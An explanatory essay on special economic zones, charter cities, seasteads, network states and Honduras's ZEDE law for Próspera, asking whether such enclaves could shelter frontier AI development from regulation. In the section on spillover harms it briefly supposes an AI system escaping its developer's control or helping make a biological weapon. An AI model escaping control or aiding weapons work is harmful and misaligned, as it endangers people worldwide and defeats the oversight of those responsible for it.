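# Charter cities, special economic zones and seasteads: can places with their own rules shelter frontier AI?

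## What are special economic zones, charter cities and seasteads?

A *special economic zone* (SEZ) is an area where a state applies different tax, customs or business rules from those in the rest of its territory. A *charter city* is a new city whose founding document gives it its own laws and institutions, often with an outside guarantor or a private operator. A *seastead* is a permanent dwelling or settlement on a floating or fixed platform at sea, and its founders usually intend it to govern itself. There are thousands of SEZs, but charter cities are mostly plans and early projects, and only a few prototype seasteads exist.

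Special economic zones, charter cities and seasteads are all *regulatory enclaves*, bounded places deliberately given different rules from those of the state around or nearest to them. An enclave's *host state* is the state whose territory or waters it lies in. Its *home states* are those whose nationals invest in it, manage it or work there. A company that hoped to develop powerful AI beyond the reach of its own government would need a host state willing not to interfere, and would still have to deal with its home state.

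### Special economic zones

UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones*, a 2019 survey by the United Nations' trade and development body, defines a zone by three criteria: a clearly marked area, a regulatory regime distinct from the rest of the economy, and infrastructure support. The distinct regime is usually the deciding criterion. An ordinary industrial park has a boundary and decent roads, but it does not count because its firms pay the same taxes and follow the same rules as firms outside.

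The special rules are usually modest. Of the 127 zone laws in the survey, 98 offer tax incentives, often a tax holiday of five to ten years, and 94 offer relief from customs duties. Only 33 contain protections for investors, though some of those are strong on paper. Yemen's law rules out expropriation, and Turkmenistan's law guarantees that later rule changes will not hurt investors in the zones. The average zone covers only about one square kilometre.

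A private company often runs a special economic zone. The government passes a zone law and sets up each zone by decree, and a public authority issues licences. A developer builds the roads and utilities and, in most countries, also manages the zone. Private firms had developed 62 per cent of the zones in developing and transition countries, according to a 2008 estimate cited by UNCTAD. In Georgia, Serbia and Uruguay, the developer also chooses the tenants and signs the contracts with them. These roles do not give the developer the power to make law. UNCTAD calls zones "necessarily a public initiative" because they depart from national rules.

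Traders used freeports for centuries, but the modern zone is usually traced to 1959 and Shannon Airport, in the west of Ireland. The airport depended on transatlantic aircraft stopping to refuel, and newer aircraft would soon have the range to fly past it. Its director, Brendan O'Regan, proposed a manufacturing zone with tax incentives beside the airport to create jobs and give aircraft a reason to keep landing. The incentives have since ended, and the zone now has the same rules as the rest of Ireland, but it still had some 170 companies with about 8,000 workers at the time of UNCTAD's survey.

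China went much further in 1980, when it authorised its first four special economic zones. One of them was Shenzhen, then a handful of fishing villages near Hong Kong. Mason and Lutter (2020), in *Introduction to Charter Cities*, describe a zone of more than 320 square kilometres in which local officials had wide freedom to experiment. Their clearest example is labour law, which Shenzhen officials worked out by trial and error rather than under orders from Beijing. What succeeded there became the basis for national reform. China's first commercial land market also opened in the zone, and foreign banks could set up branches from 1982. Mason and Lutter, writing for the Charter Cities Institute, a non-profit that promotes such cities, class Shenzhen as closer to a charter city than to a zone. This helps their case by counting the most famous success as a charter city, but they have a point,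 because Shenzhen gave officials room to write different law, while Shannon offered companies lower taxes.

In 2004 the United Arab Emirates amended its federal constitution and then passed a law on "financial free zones", which allowed a zone to have its own courts and its own contract, company and property law. According to DIFC Courts, the judiciary of the Dubai International Financial Centre, the law exempts these zones from all federal civil and commercial law but leaves UAE criminal law in force. The centre's own judges can therefore hear contract disputes between its firms in English, under the centre's own rules.

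Few zones have gone that far. UNCTAD's 2019 inventory lists 5,383 zones in 147 economies, up from an estimated 79 zones in 29 countries in 1975, and UNCTAD's *The Sustainability Practices of Special Economic Zones* (2024) still relied on the 2019 estimate. China had 2,543 zones (47 per cent), India had 373 and the United States had 262. ABRAZPE's *New global alliance of special economic zones to boost development* (2022), a notice from a Brazilian zone association, mentions associations representing over 7,000 zones, but that is a membership figure. Totals also depend heavily on what is counted. UNCTAD's, for instance, excludes 8,368 single factories that enjoy zone privileges outside any zone.

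Very few of those thousands of zones have their own civil law. *Transplanting English Law in Special Economic Zones in Asia* (Bantekas, 2022) examines four that have imported English law and set up dedicated courts: the financial centres of Dubai, Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan. According to Bantekas, the vast majority of zones rely on domestic laws and institutions. *Common Law Zones* (Bell, 2021) also lists four, but leaves out Qatar and includes the first Honduran ZEDE. A ZEDE, or Zone for Employment and Economic Development, is a type of semi-autonomous zone that Honduras created in 2013. The best known is Próspera, on the island of Roatán. Together the two lists name five zones, fewer than one in a thousand. The lists may well miss some, but they would have to miss dozens to change the picture. The UAE has more than 40 free zones, and *Doing Business In... 2025*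 (Chambers, 2025), a guide for lawyers, names only Dubai's and Abu Dhabi's financial centres as having their own civil and commercial law.

Even these five remain part of their host states. Bantekas observes that some of the financial centres operate like miniature states but are technically corporate entities under the host's law, and that the host's constitution still takes precedence over their own rules.

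### Charter cities

The economist Paul Romer introduced the idea of the charter city in a 2009 talk. He argued that poor countries need to copy good rules as much as good technology, and that this is easier in a new city than in an old one. Romer explained in an interview (NYU DRI, *Paul Romer on Charter Cities*, 2009) that such a city needs at least one existing government behind it. A state sets aside the land, and the same state or others issue the charter and promise to uphold it. Hong Kong, a Chinese city under British administration for more than a century, was the obvious model. In *Technologies, Rules, and Progress* (2010), Romer credited zones such as Shenzhen with bringing Hong Kong's rules to mainland China.

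According to Fuller's *Charter Cities Basics*, a charter city needs an uninhabited, city-sized piece of land that a government offers voluntarily, a charter that sets the rules, and freedom for residents to move in or out. A host country supplies the land, a source country supplies the people, and a guarantor country promises that the charter will stay in force, since investors and settlers may not trust the host's word, particularly after a change of government. Fuller adds that one state can fill all three roles, as China did in Shenzhen, and that a foreign guarantor's role may be temporary. A charter could provide for a referendum, after some years, on returning the city to the host's control.

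No foreign guarantor has taken on such a city. Romer worked on projects in Madagascar and Honduras, but neither was built. The Charter Cities Institute, which revived the idea from 2017, dropped the guarantor, and Mason and Lutter dismiss it as "neither desirable nor politically feasible". In their version, a private developer forms a partnership with the host state, which keeps its sovereignty. Ideally, the host hands over authority for everything except criminal law, international treaties and the constitution, so the city could write its own rules on labour, taxes, company registration and dispute resolution. They concede that the first such cities will probably get less authority.

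The boundary between a large zone and a small charter city is blurred. Mason and Lutter distinguish them by how much of the law changes, their size, their mix of industries and residents, and how far the local administration can change its own rules, all of which are matters of degree. In an opinion piece for the investment magazine fDi Intelligence, Andreas Baumgartner predicts that zones will grow into "comprehensive, autonomous cities" with their own legislation and security. Baumgartner sits on the board of a company in the field, so the forecast may reflect its commercial aims. The cities it describes would still be under the sovereignty of a host country.

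That sovereignty makes the power of zones and charter cities *delegated* power. A town council can set parking fines because a national or regional law allows it to, and a later law can take the power away. The same is true of a zone, however wide its powers. A zone may end quietly. Poland decided in 2018 to offer its zones' tax benefits across the whole country and to let the old zones lapse when their permits expired at the end of 2026. A host may also turn against a zone that its investors want to keep, in which case they argue over what the state promised and what breaking the promise will cost.

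### Seasteads

Seasteading started from impatience with this dependence. Friedman and Taylor (2012), in *Seasteading*, want governments to compete for residents as firms compete for customers. They write that free zones and charter cities would help, but that each needs the consent of an existing government, and governments have little reason to set up their own competitors. They call this a catch-22, because better policy requires more competition, which itself requires better policy. Friedman and Taylor look to the open ocean because states already claim all land.

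The first seasteads would be modified ships, and later ones might resemble oil platforms. Friedman and Taylor see an advantage in building on water because large objects are cheap to move there. A family or company that disliked its government could tow its building to another jurisdiction. They do not expect other countries to recognise a seastead as a state soon. In the medium term they aim for autonomy in practice, whatever a seastead's formal status.

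The movement has since become more cautious, and a settlement with no host country remains a hope. The Seasteading Institute, which Patri Friedman founded in 2008, now looks for host countries too. It says that building for the open ocean is expensive and that international law has not settled the status of permanent dwellings there. The institute expects many local laws to apply in a host's sheltered waters. It is also seeking a maritime flag for seasteads. A ship's *flag state* is the state where it is registered and whose law applies on board, and a ship without one has little protection from interference. CIMSEC's *Who Would Benefit Most from Seasteading?*, an article from a maritime security think tank, points out the irony that the flag ties a seastead to the system of states it was supposed to escape.

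### Who holds which powers

The table gives the usual arrangement for zones, the proposals for charter cities, and both the ambition and the present position for seasteads.

| | Special economic zone | Charter city | Seastead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the law? | The host state, with detailed rules from a zone authority | The city, except for criminal law, treaties and the constitution | Residents or owners, in the plans; for now, a flag state or host state |
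| Who judges? | The host state's courts; in a handful of zones, the zone's own | The city's courts or arbitrators in business disputes; the host state in criminal cases | A body of the residents' choosing, in the plans; for now, the courts of a flag state or host state |
| Who taxes? | The host state, at reduced rates | The city, within the terms of its charter | The seastead, through fees, in the plans; a host state may tax in its own waters |
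| Who polices? | The host state | The host state, a guarantor or the city, depending on the charter | Private guards, in the plans; the host state in its own waters |
| Who can end it? | The host state, by repeal or by letting the status expire | The host state, though a guarantor or a treaty may make this costly | A host state or flag state, by withdrawing its consent |

### How far a state's law reaches

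An enclave's special rules apply only within one area of land or water. States also claim authority over people and events outside their territory, so a state's laws can still apply to someone who has left it. Most claims of jurisdiction are based on territory, nationality or effects within the state.

*Territory* is the most familiar basis for jurisdiction. A state's law applies to whoever is inside its borders, so a Canadian tourist who speeds on a Spanish motorway gets a Spanish fine. Zones and charter cities are partial exceptions, in which the host state agrees not to apply some of its law to part of its land.

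A state may also apply its law to its *nationals* wherever they live. The United States taxes its citizens on their worldwide income, so an American teacher in Lisbon has to file an American tax return as well as a Portuguese one. Companies have a nationality too, usually that of the country where they registered, and moving the office abroad does not change it.

Finally, a state may act against conduct abroad that has *effects* on its own people or market. Suppose three foreign makers of washing machines meet in Singapore and agree to raise the prices they charge American shops. American competition law can still apply to them. Governments dispute this ground more than the others, because the conduct may be legal where it happens.

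An enclave's exemptions bind only the state that grants them. Other states keep their *extraterritorial jurisdiction*, the power to apply their laws to people or acts outside their territory. Honduras, for example, can exempt a zone from Honduran company law, but it cannot release an American resident of that zone from American taxes.

A state's law may apply abroad, but its police cannot normally make an arrest in another country without that country's consent. The state can still ask for extradition, wait for the suspect to travel, seize property within its own borders, or shut a company out of its market. Distance therefore gives people in an enclave some protection, but how much depends on what they own elsewhere, where they want to travel, and to whom they want to sell.

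### The AI project and the rules it might avoid

A *frontier AI project* develops a model at or near the best capability of its time. It needs a great deal of *compute*, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the processing done on them. The result is a file of numbers, the model's trained parameters or "weights". Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and run it on sufficiently powerful hardware, so the model no longer depends on the place that produced it. A developer might look for an enclave to avoid several kinds of rule. Testing rules require checks for dangerous abilities before the public gets access to a model. Training limits restrict how large or capable a model anyone may build. Liability rules make a developer pay for harm that its model causes, and export rules restrict the sale or transfer of advanced chips or models to other countries.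 Moving would help more with some of these rules than with others. If a training limit applies only to data centres on a state's own soil, a developer can escape it by building elsewhere. But a harmed customer can bring a liability claim in their own country, and an export rule can stop the chips from reaching the enclave.

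## Why do people build places with their own rules, and have they delivered?

Most people who have argued for enclaves wanted well-run suburbs, cheap electricity in poor countries, or a society with fewer laws and lower taxes, and were not thinking about AI. They share a belief that governments behave better when people can leave them. Much of the theory behind that belief goes back to an article about American local government.

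### Voting by moving house

Economists in the 1950s doubted that any market could settle how much a government should spend on *public goods*, such as national defence, which everybody enjoys at once. Rational taxpayers will understate how much they want such a good and hope that others pay for it. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that the problem is smaller for local services because families can choose where to live. Parents pick a suburb that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer picks one with a municipal course. Their choices show which services they will pay for. Each town offers a package of taxes and services, and people sort themselves among the packages, so the towns don't need to work out what anyone wants.

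The model rests on seven assumptions:

- People can move freely, and they go wherever best suits their fixed preferences.
- They know how towns differ in taxes and services.
- They have many towns to choose from.
- Jobs tie nobody down. Everyone might as well live on dividends.
- No town's services help or harm the people of another town.
- Each town has an ideal population, at which its services cost least per head, because something there (land, or a beach) is in fixed supply.
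- Towns below their ideal size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to lose them.

Tiebout knew that real people have jobs and imperfect knowledge, and that moving costs money, so the outcome would only approximate that of a market. His model would need an infinite number of towns, each with a different package, to match a market exactly. Each person could then become "his own municipal government", and Tiebout dropped this version as too unrealistic even for a first approximation.

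The article largely takes the towns and their packages as given. Promoters of enclaves also need a reason for new places to form. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2006) suggests that if existing governments serve some people badly, new jurisdictions may form to attract them, as new firms do in a market. But James Buchanan, who later won the Nobel prize, thought that mobility caused inefficiency, according to *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs'*, a study of an unpublished manuscript. This can happen when a rich taxpayer leaves town to save money, because the neighbours then have to pay for the same roads with one contributor fewer.

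Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) introduced two terms that are central to this debate. *Exit* means leaving a firm, school or country that has got worse, and *voice* means staying and trying to change it by complaining, organising or voting. The two can reinforce each other, since a complaint carries more weight from someone who might leave. But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to the lorries, and their leaving put little pressure on the railway because it could count on public money. Similarly, if the companies that suffer most from slow judges move into a zone with its own court, the campaign to reform the national courts could lose its most influential members.

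### Romer and the problem of promises

Romer observed in the magazine Prospect that a 100-watt bulb costs less than one American cent an hour to run, which most Africans could afford, yet students in Guinea did their homework under the lights of an airport car park. Romer blamed the rules in poor countries, where power companies stay away because a government might seize what they build, and those that do come can charge monopoly prices or bribe officials.

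A well-meaning leader cannot fix this just by promising to behave. Romer uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper would like to free his victim, and the victim swears not to go to the police. Both would be better off if the promise could be made binding, but it can't, so the kidnapper kills the victim. Investors face a similar problem with a government whose successor may cancel the deal.

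Romer's answer to this *commitment problem* was the foreign guarantor. The host would sign a treaty like the one that gave Britain its rights in Hong Kong, and could then break its word only by invading. Romer thought such treaties hold even when the host comes to hate them, and cited Cuba, which has tolerated the American base at Guantánamo Bay. Weaker arrangements had already failed. In the 1990s Singapore helped build new cities in China and Indonesia, but local governments had kept discretionary powers and used them to interfere once Singapore had paid for the infrastructure.

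The city also had to be new. In *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*, Romer argues that a country has to persuade or coerce millions of people before it can change its rules, while a city on empty land only has to attract people who already like its rules. In Stockholm, most residents opposed a congestion charge for drivers before a seven-month trial, but 52 per cent voted to keep it afterwards. A new city could have the charge from its first day, without having to win over existing residents.

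Romer saw the charter city partly as a substitute for migration. In a Q&A for the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, he cites estimates that a typical Haitian worker earns a seventh of what the same person would earn in the United States, and that 700 million people would emigrate if they could. He argues that voters in rich countries will not admit them, so charter cities should bring those countries' rules to them.

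Without a willing guarantor, this part of the proposal remains untested, and later charter city projects have had to look for other ways to bind the host.

### Government as an industry

The founders of seasteading distrusted governments more deeply. Patri Friedman and his co-founder, the engineer Wayne Gramlich, wanted room to experiment with "political, economic, and social systems" (Taylor, 2010, *Governing Seasteads*). They argued that bad models of government would fail and the average would improve over time, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

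Friedman gave the economic argument in *Beyond Folk Activism* (Cato Unbound, 2009). He treats government as an industry that is hard for newcomers to enter, because a new government must first win "a war, an election, or a revolution", and hard for customers to leave, because emigration is expensive and painful. Firms in such an industry exploit their customers, and Friedman thinks it futile to lecture them about better policy. An ocean platform is expensive, but it is a cheaper way to start a government than a war. Friedman adds that nobody can work out the best form of government from theory, so people need somewhere to try out many forms.

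According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, Friedman got the idea of movable land from a line in a book by his father, the economist David Friedman, about how differently governments would behave if everyone lived in trailers. Friedman and Taylor later explained why floating property matters. When a town on land raises taxes or lets its schools decline, house prices fall at once, so owners lose money even if they sell and leave. A floating house keeps more of its value because the buyer can tow it somewhere better. They also expect residents to leave a badly run seastead gradually, whereas changing a badly run country might take a revolution.

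Their best historical case is the Bajau Laut, a people of Southeast Asia who lived entirely on boats until the 1950s. Groups of five to fifty families moored together and traded with a lord on the coast in return for protection from slave raiders. They could always find another lord further along the shore, so the lords had to compete, and the Bajau Laut got reasonable terms even though their neighbours despised them. It is a good example, but these families needed little more than a sheltered anchorage, fresh water, firewood and someone to trade with. A household or company that depends on schools, power lines or specialised staff cannot bargain as freely.

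The economist Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *I'm Not Seaing It* that trailers and trailer parks already let people drive away from a bad local government, but have not produced a wave of new political systems. In *The Problem with Seasteading*, Lee grants that people treat us better when we can walk away, but thinks Friedman's theory misunderstands how mobility, wealth and government power are related. Friedman and Taylor cite Lee when they concede that work and social ties keep people in place far more than the cost of moving a building does. They expect floating homes to have only a minor effect on competition between governments, and put more hope in businesses that can relocate.

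### The network state

Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, reverses the order in "On Network States", a chapter of his book *The Network State*, by putting people before land. A founder gathers an online community around a moral principle that the rest of the world rejects, which might be as modest as "sugar bad". The community learns to act together, raises money from its members, and buys homes and offices in many countries. Once a census recorded on a blockchain shows enough people, income and property, the community seeks recognition from an existing government. It counts as a *network state* only after it is recognized.

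Members of Srinivasan's proposed "network state" join by signing a "social smart contract", software that gives an administrator limited power over their digital accounts. If someone broke the rules, the administrator might, after an online trial, freeze their deposit and lock the community's electronic doors to them. Srinivasan contrasts "51% democracy", in which a bare majority can overrule everyone else, with "100% democracy", in which every member has chosen to join and may leave. He argues that any form of government is legitimate if the governed consent to it, and compares such a community to Ford, whose customers do not care how it runs its internal affairs and whose employees can quit if they dislike them.

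For a long time, a network state would leave violent crime to the authorities of the surrounding country. Its buildings would be subject to local law, so until a government recognised it, it would have less legal independence than a free zone in Dubai. In *We need network societies, not network states*, Siddarth, Weyl and Slaughter call Balaji Srinivasan's book *The Network State* "slapdash but sincere". They warn that it shouldn't be dismissed as fringe, since many prominent people in Silicon Valley have endorsed it.

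### Who can leave, and who gets a vote?

All these proposals rely on people being able to leave, which is easiest for those with money, portable skills and a good passport. Defenders answer that a few people who move can protect everyone. A supermarket keeps its prices down because some shoppers compare them, and shoppers who never look pay the same prices. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* applies this argument to local government, using a survey of more than 500 households to present evidence that a class of informed residents may be enough to make towns compete. Friedman and Taylor likewise argue that seasteads could benefit people who would never live at sea.

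The reply works if the government has to treat movers and stayers alike. A supermarket cannot easily charge less only to customers who shop around, but a state can easily use a special economic zone to offer tax holidays and quick permits to companies that might go elsewhere. Everybody else stays under the old rules. Competition then benefits the stayers only if the zone creates jobs for them or its rules later spread, as Shenzhen's did.

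People who move to these places may also have no say in how they are governed. In the Center for Global Development piece, Romer accepts that residents of a charter city might not vote at first, and compares them to American green card holders, who live under laws made by other people's representatives. The officials who ran the police and courts could instead answer to voters in another country, such as Australia. Post-war Hong Kong worked like this, with "residents who were not voters and voters who were not residents". Romer adds that some migrants would prefer this arrangement. For example, Sunnis and Shiites who had fled Iraq might feel safer with Australian police than with an elected local chief from the other side. Romer answers the charge of colonialism by saying that both the host and the residents choose freely, and that nobody calls it colonialism when Canada lets a Haitian family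 settle in Vancouver. Romer also ruled out Haiti as a host at the time, because a country under foreign military occupation could not give real consent.

These replies are stronger as a case for moving than as an account of what happens twenty years later. A green-card holder can usually become a citizen and lives among voters who use the same roads and courts, but Australians would have little reason to notice if police in a city thousands of miles away began to take bribes. Romer says that residents should gain local democracy over time, but doesn't specify who would decide when. Srinivasan's communities have a related weakness. The founder keeps power for "hard but important non-consensus decisions", and the members' remedy is to leave, which gets harder each year as they make friends, find work and buy property there.

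The historian Quinn Slobodian makes the broadest version of the complaint in *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), subtitled in part "the dream of a world without democracy". He follows free-market thinkers from Hong Kong, which Milton Friedman admired for its economic freedom despite its lack of elections, through Singapore and Dubai to the start-up societies of Silicon Valley. He argues that zones attract these thinkers because they put property and contracts out of voters' reach. Some of the evidence comes from Patri Friedman, Milton's grandson, whose Cato Unbound essay has a section headed "Democracy Is Not The Answer". There he writes that libertarians cannot expect to win elections because at most 16 per cent of people hold libertarian beliefs.

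Defenders consider this the more tolerant choice for a minority that cannot win an election, because it goes elsewhere to live by its views instead of imposing them on others. Leaving may also help those who stay behind. Romer gives the example of Pennsylvania. Charles II could not get religious tolerance accepted in England, but he gave William Penn a colony where Penn's charter guaranteed it. Quakers and others moved there, neighbouring colonies came under pressure to follow, and the principle ended up in the American Bill of Rights.

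Slobodian's criticism is strong against zones that a government imposes on people who already live there, or that let wealthy residents keep the benefits of a country while escaping its taxes. It is weaker against a group that buys an empty site, pays its way and lets people leave. Which kind a project becomes depends on where it is, who already lives nearby and what it still owes the host country, whatever its founders' motives.

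### Have zones raised investment, jobs and growth?

The best evidence of success comes from China, which created its zones in several rounds. Jin Wang's *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones* (2013) compares changes in municipalities that received a zone in earlier rounds with changes in those that received one later. It doesn't simply compare places with and without zones, because those that got a zone early may have been promising anyway. The zones raised foreign investment per person by about 22 per cent and did not crowd out domestic investment. Wages rose by about 8 per cent and the cost of living by about 5 per cent, so workers' purchasing power increased. Zones from later rounds brought smaller benefits and distorted firms' choice of location more.

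A zone may produce such results only by luring firms from the next town. Yi Lu, Jin Wang and Lianming Zhu examined this more closely in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (2019) by combining data on individual firms with maps of the zones. Investment, employment, output, productivity and wages all rose in the designated areas. The arrival of new firms explained more of the gain than growth among existing ones.

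Results from other countries are weaker. Meir Alkon's *Do Special Economic Zones Induce Developmental Spillovers?* (2018) found that India's zones had not produced wider development around them. But *Place-Based Policies, Structural Change and Female Labor* (2024), by Johannes Gallé and colleagues, found that Indian zones set up between 2005 and 2013 helped move workers, especially women, out of farming and into manufacturing and services. Both may be right, since a factory can employ people from nearby villages without bringing them better schools or water.

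In *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries* (2019), Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used night-time satellite images to measure the brightness of 346 zones in 22 countries, because few zones publish reliable output figures. Growth was hard to sustain, as was any shift towards more advanced industries. Larger zones did better, and location mattered a lot. Night lights are a crude measure, particularly for a zone full of offices, but the results fit Romer's claim in Prospect that the history of development is "littered with failed examples" of zones. He thought Mauritius had succeeded because it already had low crime and decent infrastructure, and the only bad rules its zone needed to remove were restrictions on trade.

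The Chinese studies don't show that private cities would work, because China's zones were projects of a strong national state. The state appointed the officials and controlled the police, courts and land. It could build ports and roads in advance, and it had good reason to keep its promises because it wanted the experiment to succeed. A private developer has to buy or lease the land, borrow at commercial rates, and trust a host government that may change at the next election, which is a form of the commitment problem that Shenzhen didn't face.

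China's zones also had a different starting point. Around 1980 Chinese law all but excluded foreign firms and private business, so even a partial exemption was worth a great deal. A new city in a country that already allows both has less to offer. Wang found that later zones did less, as one would expect if the first exemptions were the most valuable. Finally, the studies measure the combined effect of tax cuts, cheap land, infrastructure and looser rules, so they cannot isolate how much of the gain came from the rules. None of the zones governed itself in the way that Friedman or Srinivasan want, and there are too few charter cities and seasteads for a similar test.

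### When the harm reaches people far away

The case for competition between governments changes most when an activity can harm people who live elsewhere. Tiebout's model assumes there are no such effects, but he also discusses what happens when there are. For example, a town gains if its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers if the neighbour neglects its policing. Where the effects are large enough, he suggests "some form of integration" and gives the example of the FBI, which does work that local police cannot handle alone. The theory that enclave promoters often cite therefore includes an argument for central authority over dangerous spillovers.

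Enclaves already face milder versions of the problem. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, calls Tiebout's article arguably the main intellectual foundation of the "tax competitiveness agenda", in which countries cut taxes to attract capital. A haven gains fees while other states lose revenue. Devpolicy's *Why charter cities have failed* (2019) considers a hypothetical charter city in Mexico that succeeds and attracts more migrants than it can admit. Shantytowns would grow outside its border, where neither the host country nor a distant guarantor country would be well placed to police them.

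Dangerous AI would be a much larger spillover. Suppose an enclave could earn $1 billion by hosting a project with a one per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage around the world. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the gain. But if the enclave would suffer only a ten-thousandth of the damage, its expected loss is $1 million, and the project looks like an excellent deal. Even an honest and sensible government could accept it, because competitive governments are supposed to serve their own residents.

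More competition makes this worse. In Tiebout's model, people get closer to what they want when communities are more numerous and more varied. But the developer of a hazardous project needs only one willing host. If ten enclaves decide independently and each is 95 per cent likely to refuse, the chance that at least one accepts is about 40 per cent. With fifty enclaves, it is about 92 per cent.

The argument from experiment is also weaker for frontier AI. Friedman wants many small trials because failures teach everyone something and hurt only the volunteers. That is a good reason to let a city try a new land tax or a new kind of company law. But the harm from an AI system that escaped its developer's control, or helped someone make a biological weapon, would not be limited to the volunteers.

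Consent fails for the same reason. Srinivasan partly admits this in The Network State, where he says the comparison with Ford holds only "so long as you can opt out of Ford's ecosystem completely". He adds that people might deserve "some kind of say" in how Google runs, because it is harder to avoid. He treats such cases as exceptions, but they would be the norm for powerful AI systems. A farmer in Kenya, for example, could neither join the enclave that built such a system nor move away from its effects.

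Romer's answer to the commitment problem also has a drawback when applied to AI. Investors in a power station want a promise that the rules will not change for decades. If the same promise covers AI development, the host may be unable to tighten the rules when researchers discover a new danger. A foreign guarantor would help in one respect, because other governments would know whom to hold responsible, but a purely private charter city has no such guarantor.

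Defenders reply that too much caution also harms people abroad. Friedman and Taylor argue that American drug regulation has greatly slowed medical progress, harming patients everywhere. If the large states regulated AI badly, an enclave might develop treatments or tools that the whole world would use. This is a fair argument against rules that are merely too strict, but it is much weaker for a project whose worst outcome is a global disaster, because a delayed benefit can still arrive, while some disasters cannot be undone. Friedman and Taylor describe protection against such "existential risks" as a global public good that the world underprovides for lack of international coordination. They expect better rules to help, but they do not explain why competing governments would supply that coordination.

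None of this matters for most of what enclaves do. The quality of a zone's commercial court and the speed of its company registration mainly affect people who chose to be there, as would an AI firm that sold accounting software from the zone. Friedman and Taylor rely on fear of outside governments to deter seasteads from hosting riskier businesses. They warn that "the slightest suggestion" of drug exports or terrorist finance would threaten a seastead's existence, and they rule out anonymous banking for that reason. An enclave that depended on its neighbours' tolerance would have the same motive to turn away a dangerous AI project, if the neighbours could find out about the project and punish it.

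## How did Próspera get its own law, and what did that law cover?

Honduras changed its constitution twice to allow places with their own law. The Supreme Court struck down the first version in 2012. The second created zones called ZEDEs, and Próspera was the first to be approved. The fullest account of how Próspera was approved is its developer's own pleading in a case against Honduras, which is worth comparing with the statute, the zone's charter and critics' objections.

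### The first attempt

In 2011 Honduras's Congress amended the constitution to allow *special development regions*, or REDs from their Spanish name, and then passed a law to create them. A RED would have had its own courts, police and taxes. President Porfirio Lobo's chief of staff, Octavio Sánchez, had taken up Paul Romer's idea of charter cities, and Romer became the plan's best-known adviser. No foreign state had agreed to act as guarantor, so a Transparency Commission of respected outsiders was to supervise the regions. Lobo named Romer and four others to it in December 2011.

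The arrangement lasted nine months. In September 2012 the five learned from the press that the government had signed an agreement with a private developer without showing it to them. The decree appointing them had also never appeared in the official gazette, so the commission had no legal standing. Romer and the other members withdrew.

In October the Supreme Court ruled that the REDs violated the constitution, in part because they gave up sovereignty over national territory. Two months later Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber. All four had voted against the REDs, although the immediate dispute was about a law on purging the police.

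Congress then tried again with a constitutional amendment, which in Honduras needs approval in two successive annual sessions. It passed the amendment on 23 January 2013 and was able to ratify it on 30 January because a new session had begun in between. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Prospectus On Próspera*, a long blog essay, the new version made it clearer that the zones remained under Honduran sovereignty, and the court that approved it was full of government supporters. Próspera's co-founder, Erick Brimen, points out in *Honduras Próspera* (2026) that 102 of 128 deputies voted for the law that set up the zones, and that the court upheld it unanimously. Both accounts may be right, but the ruling could give investors only limited comfort, because Congress had just reshaped the court and a later Congress could do so again.

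### What the ZEDE law handed over

The *Organic Law*, which set up the zones, appeared in the gazette in September 2013 as the National Congress of Honduras' *Decreto No. 120-2013* (2013). A firm in an ordinary special economic zone follows national law except where it has an exemption. For a ZEDE, Article 41 instead lists the few national laws that apply: those on the flag and other national symbols, those on the territorial sea, and, for the time being, criminal law. The constitution and treaties also apply where relevant, and they rank above the Organic Law. The zone's own rules rank last and cover everything else.

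The table shows how the law divides the main powers. It is based on the text in the National Congress of Honduras' *Official ZEDE Statute, Unofficial English Translation, and Commentary* (2013).

| Matter | Who decides | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, foreign affairs, elections, identity cards and passports | Honduras | 1 |
| Crimes and penalties | Honduras, until Congress approves a different code for the zone | 41 |
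| Police, prosecution, intelligence and prisons | The zone | 22 |
| Civil and commercial law | The zone | 8, 41 |
| Judges | Honduras's Judicial Council, from an oversight committee's list | 15 |
| Taxes | The zone, up to 12 per cent on personal income, 16 per cent on company income and 5 per cent on value added | 29 |
| Schools, health care and social security | The zone | 33, 34 |
| Ports and airports | The zone | 31 |
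| Working conditions | The zone, within labour treaties and a quota for Honduran workers | 35, 36 |

The Honduran criminal code applied in a zone only until the zone wrote its own or borrowed another country's. The same clause covered extradition, and many Hondurans feared that criminals would use the zones as refuges. Radio América reported that a governing-party deputy had given assurances that extradition would still apply. The lawyer Raúl Pineda Alvarado replied that this was valid in theory, but that people should look at the intention behind the clause. But Congress had to approve any replacement for the Honduran code, so a zone could not legalise a crime by itself.

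The Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices, or CAMP, oversees all the zones. The president appoints its 21 members and Congress ratifies them, but the committee fills its own vacancies. For each zone, it approves or rejects the rules, draws up the list of candidates for the courts, and appoints the chief executive, the *Technical Secretary*. The Technical Secretary must be Honduran by birth and serves for seven years. In a thinly populated zone, the developer nominates the Technical Secretary.

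Population density also determines whether local people vote on a zone. A zone in a densely populated area needs a plebiscite, while elsewhere a certificate from the National Statistics Institute is enough. Article 39 had already placed every thinly populated area along the Caribbean coast and the Gulf of Fonseca under the ZEDE system. Próspera took this route, relying on a 2015 opinion that set the limit at 35 inhabitants per square kilometre. It therefore needed neither a vote on the island nor a further vote in Congress.

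The rules on land worried neighbours most. Article 28 allowed the state, acting through a zone, to expropriate property that the zone needed for its expansion, if it paid compensation and CAMP agreed. The owner could object only in arbitration, and could not get an order to stop the process in the meantime. The Próspera ZEDE website promises that the zone will accept land only from willing owners and will refuse any that the state has expropriated. The law did not require this, so neighbours would have had to trust the zone to keep its promise.

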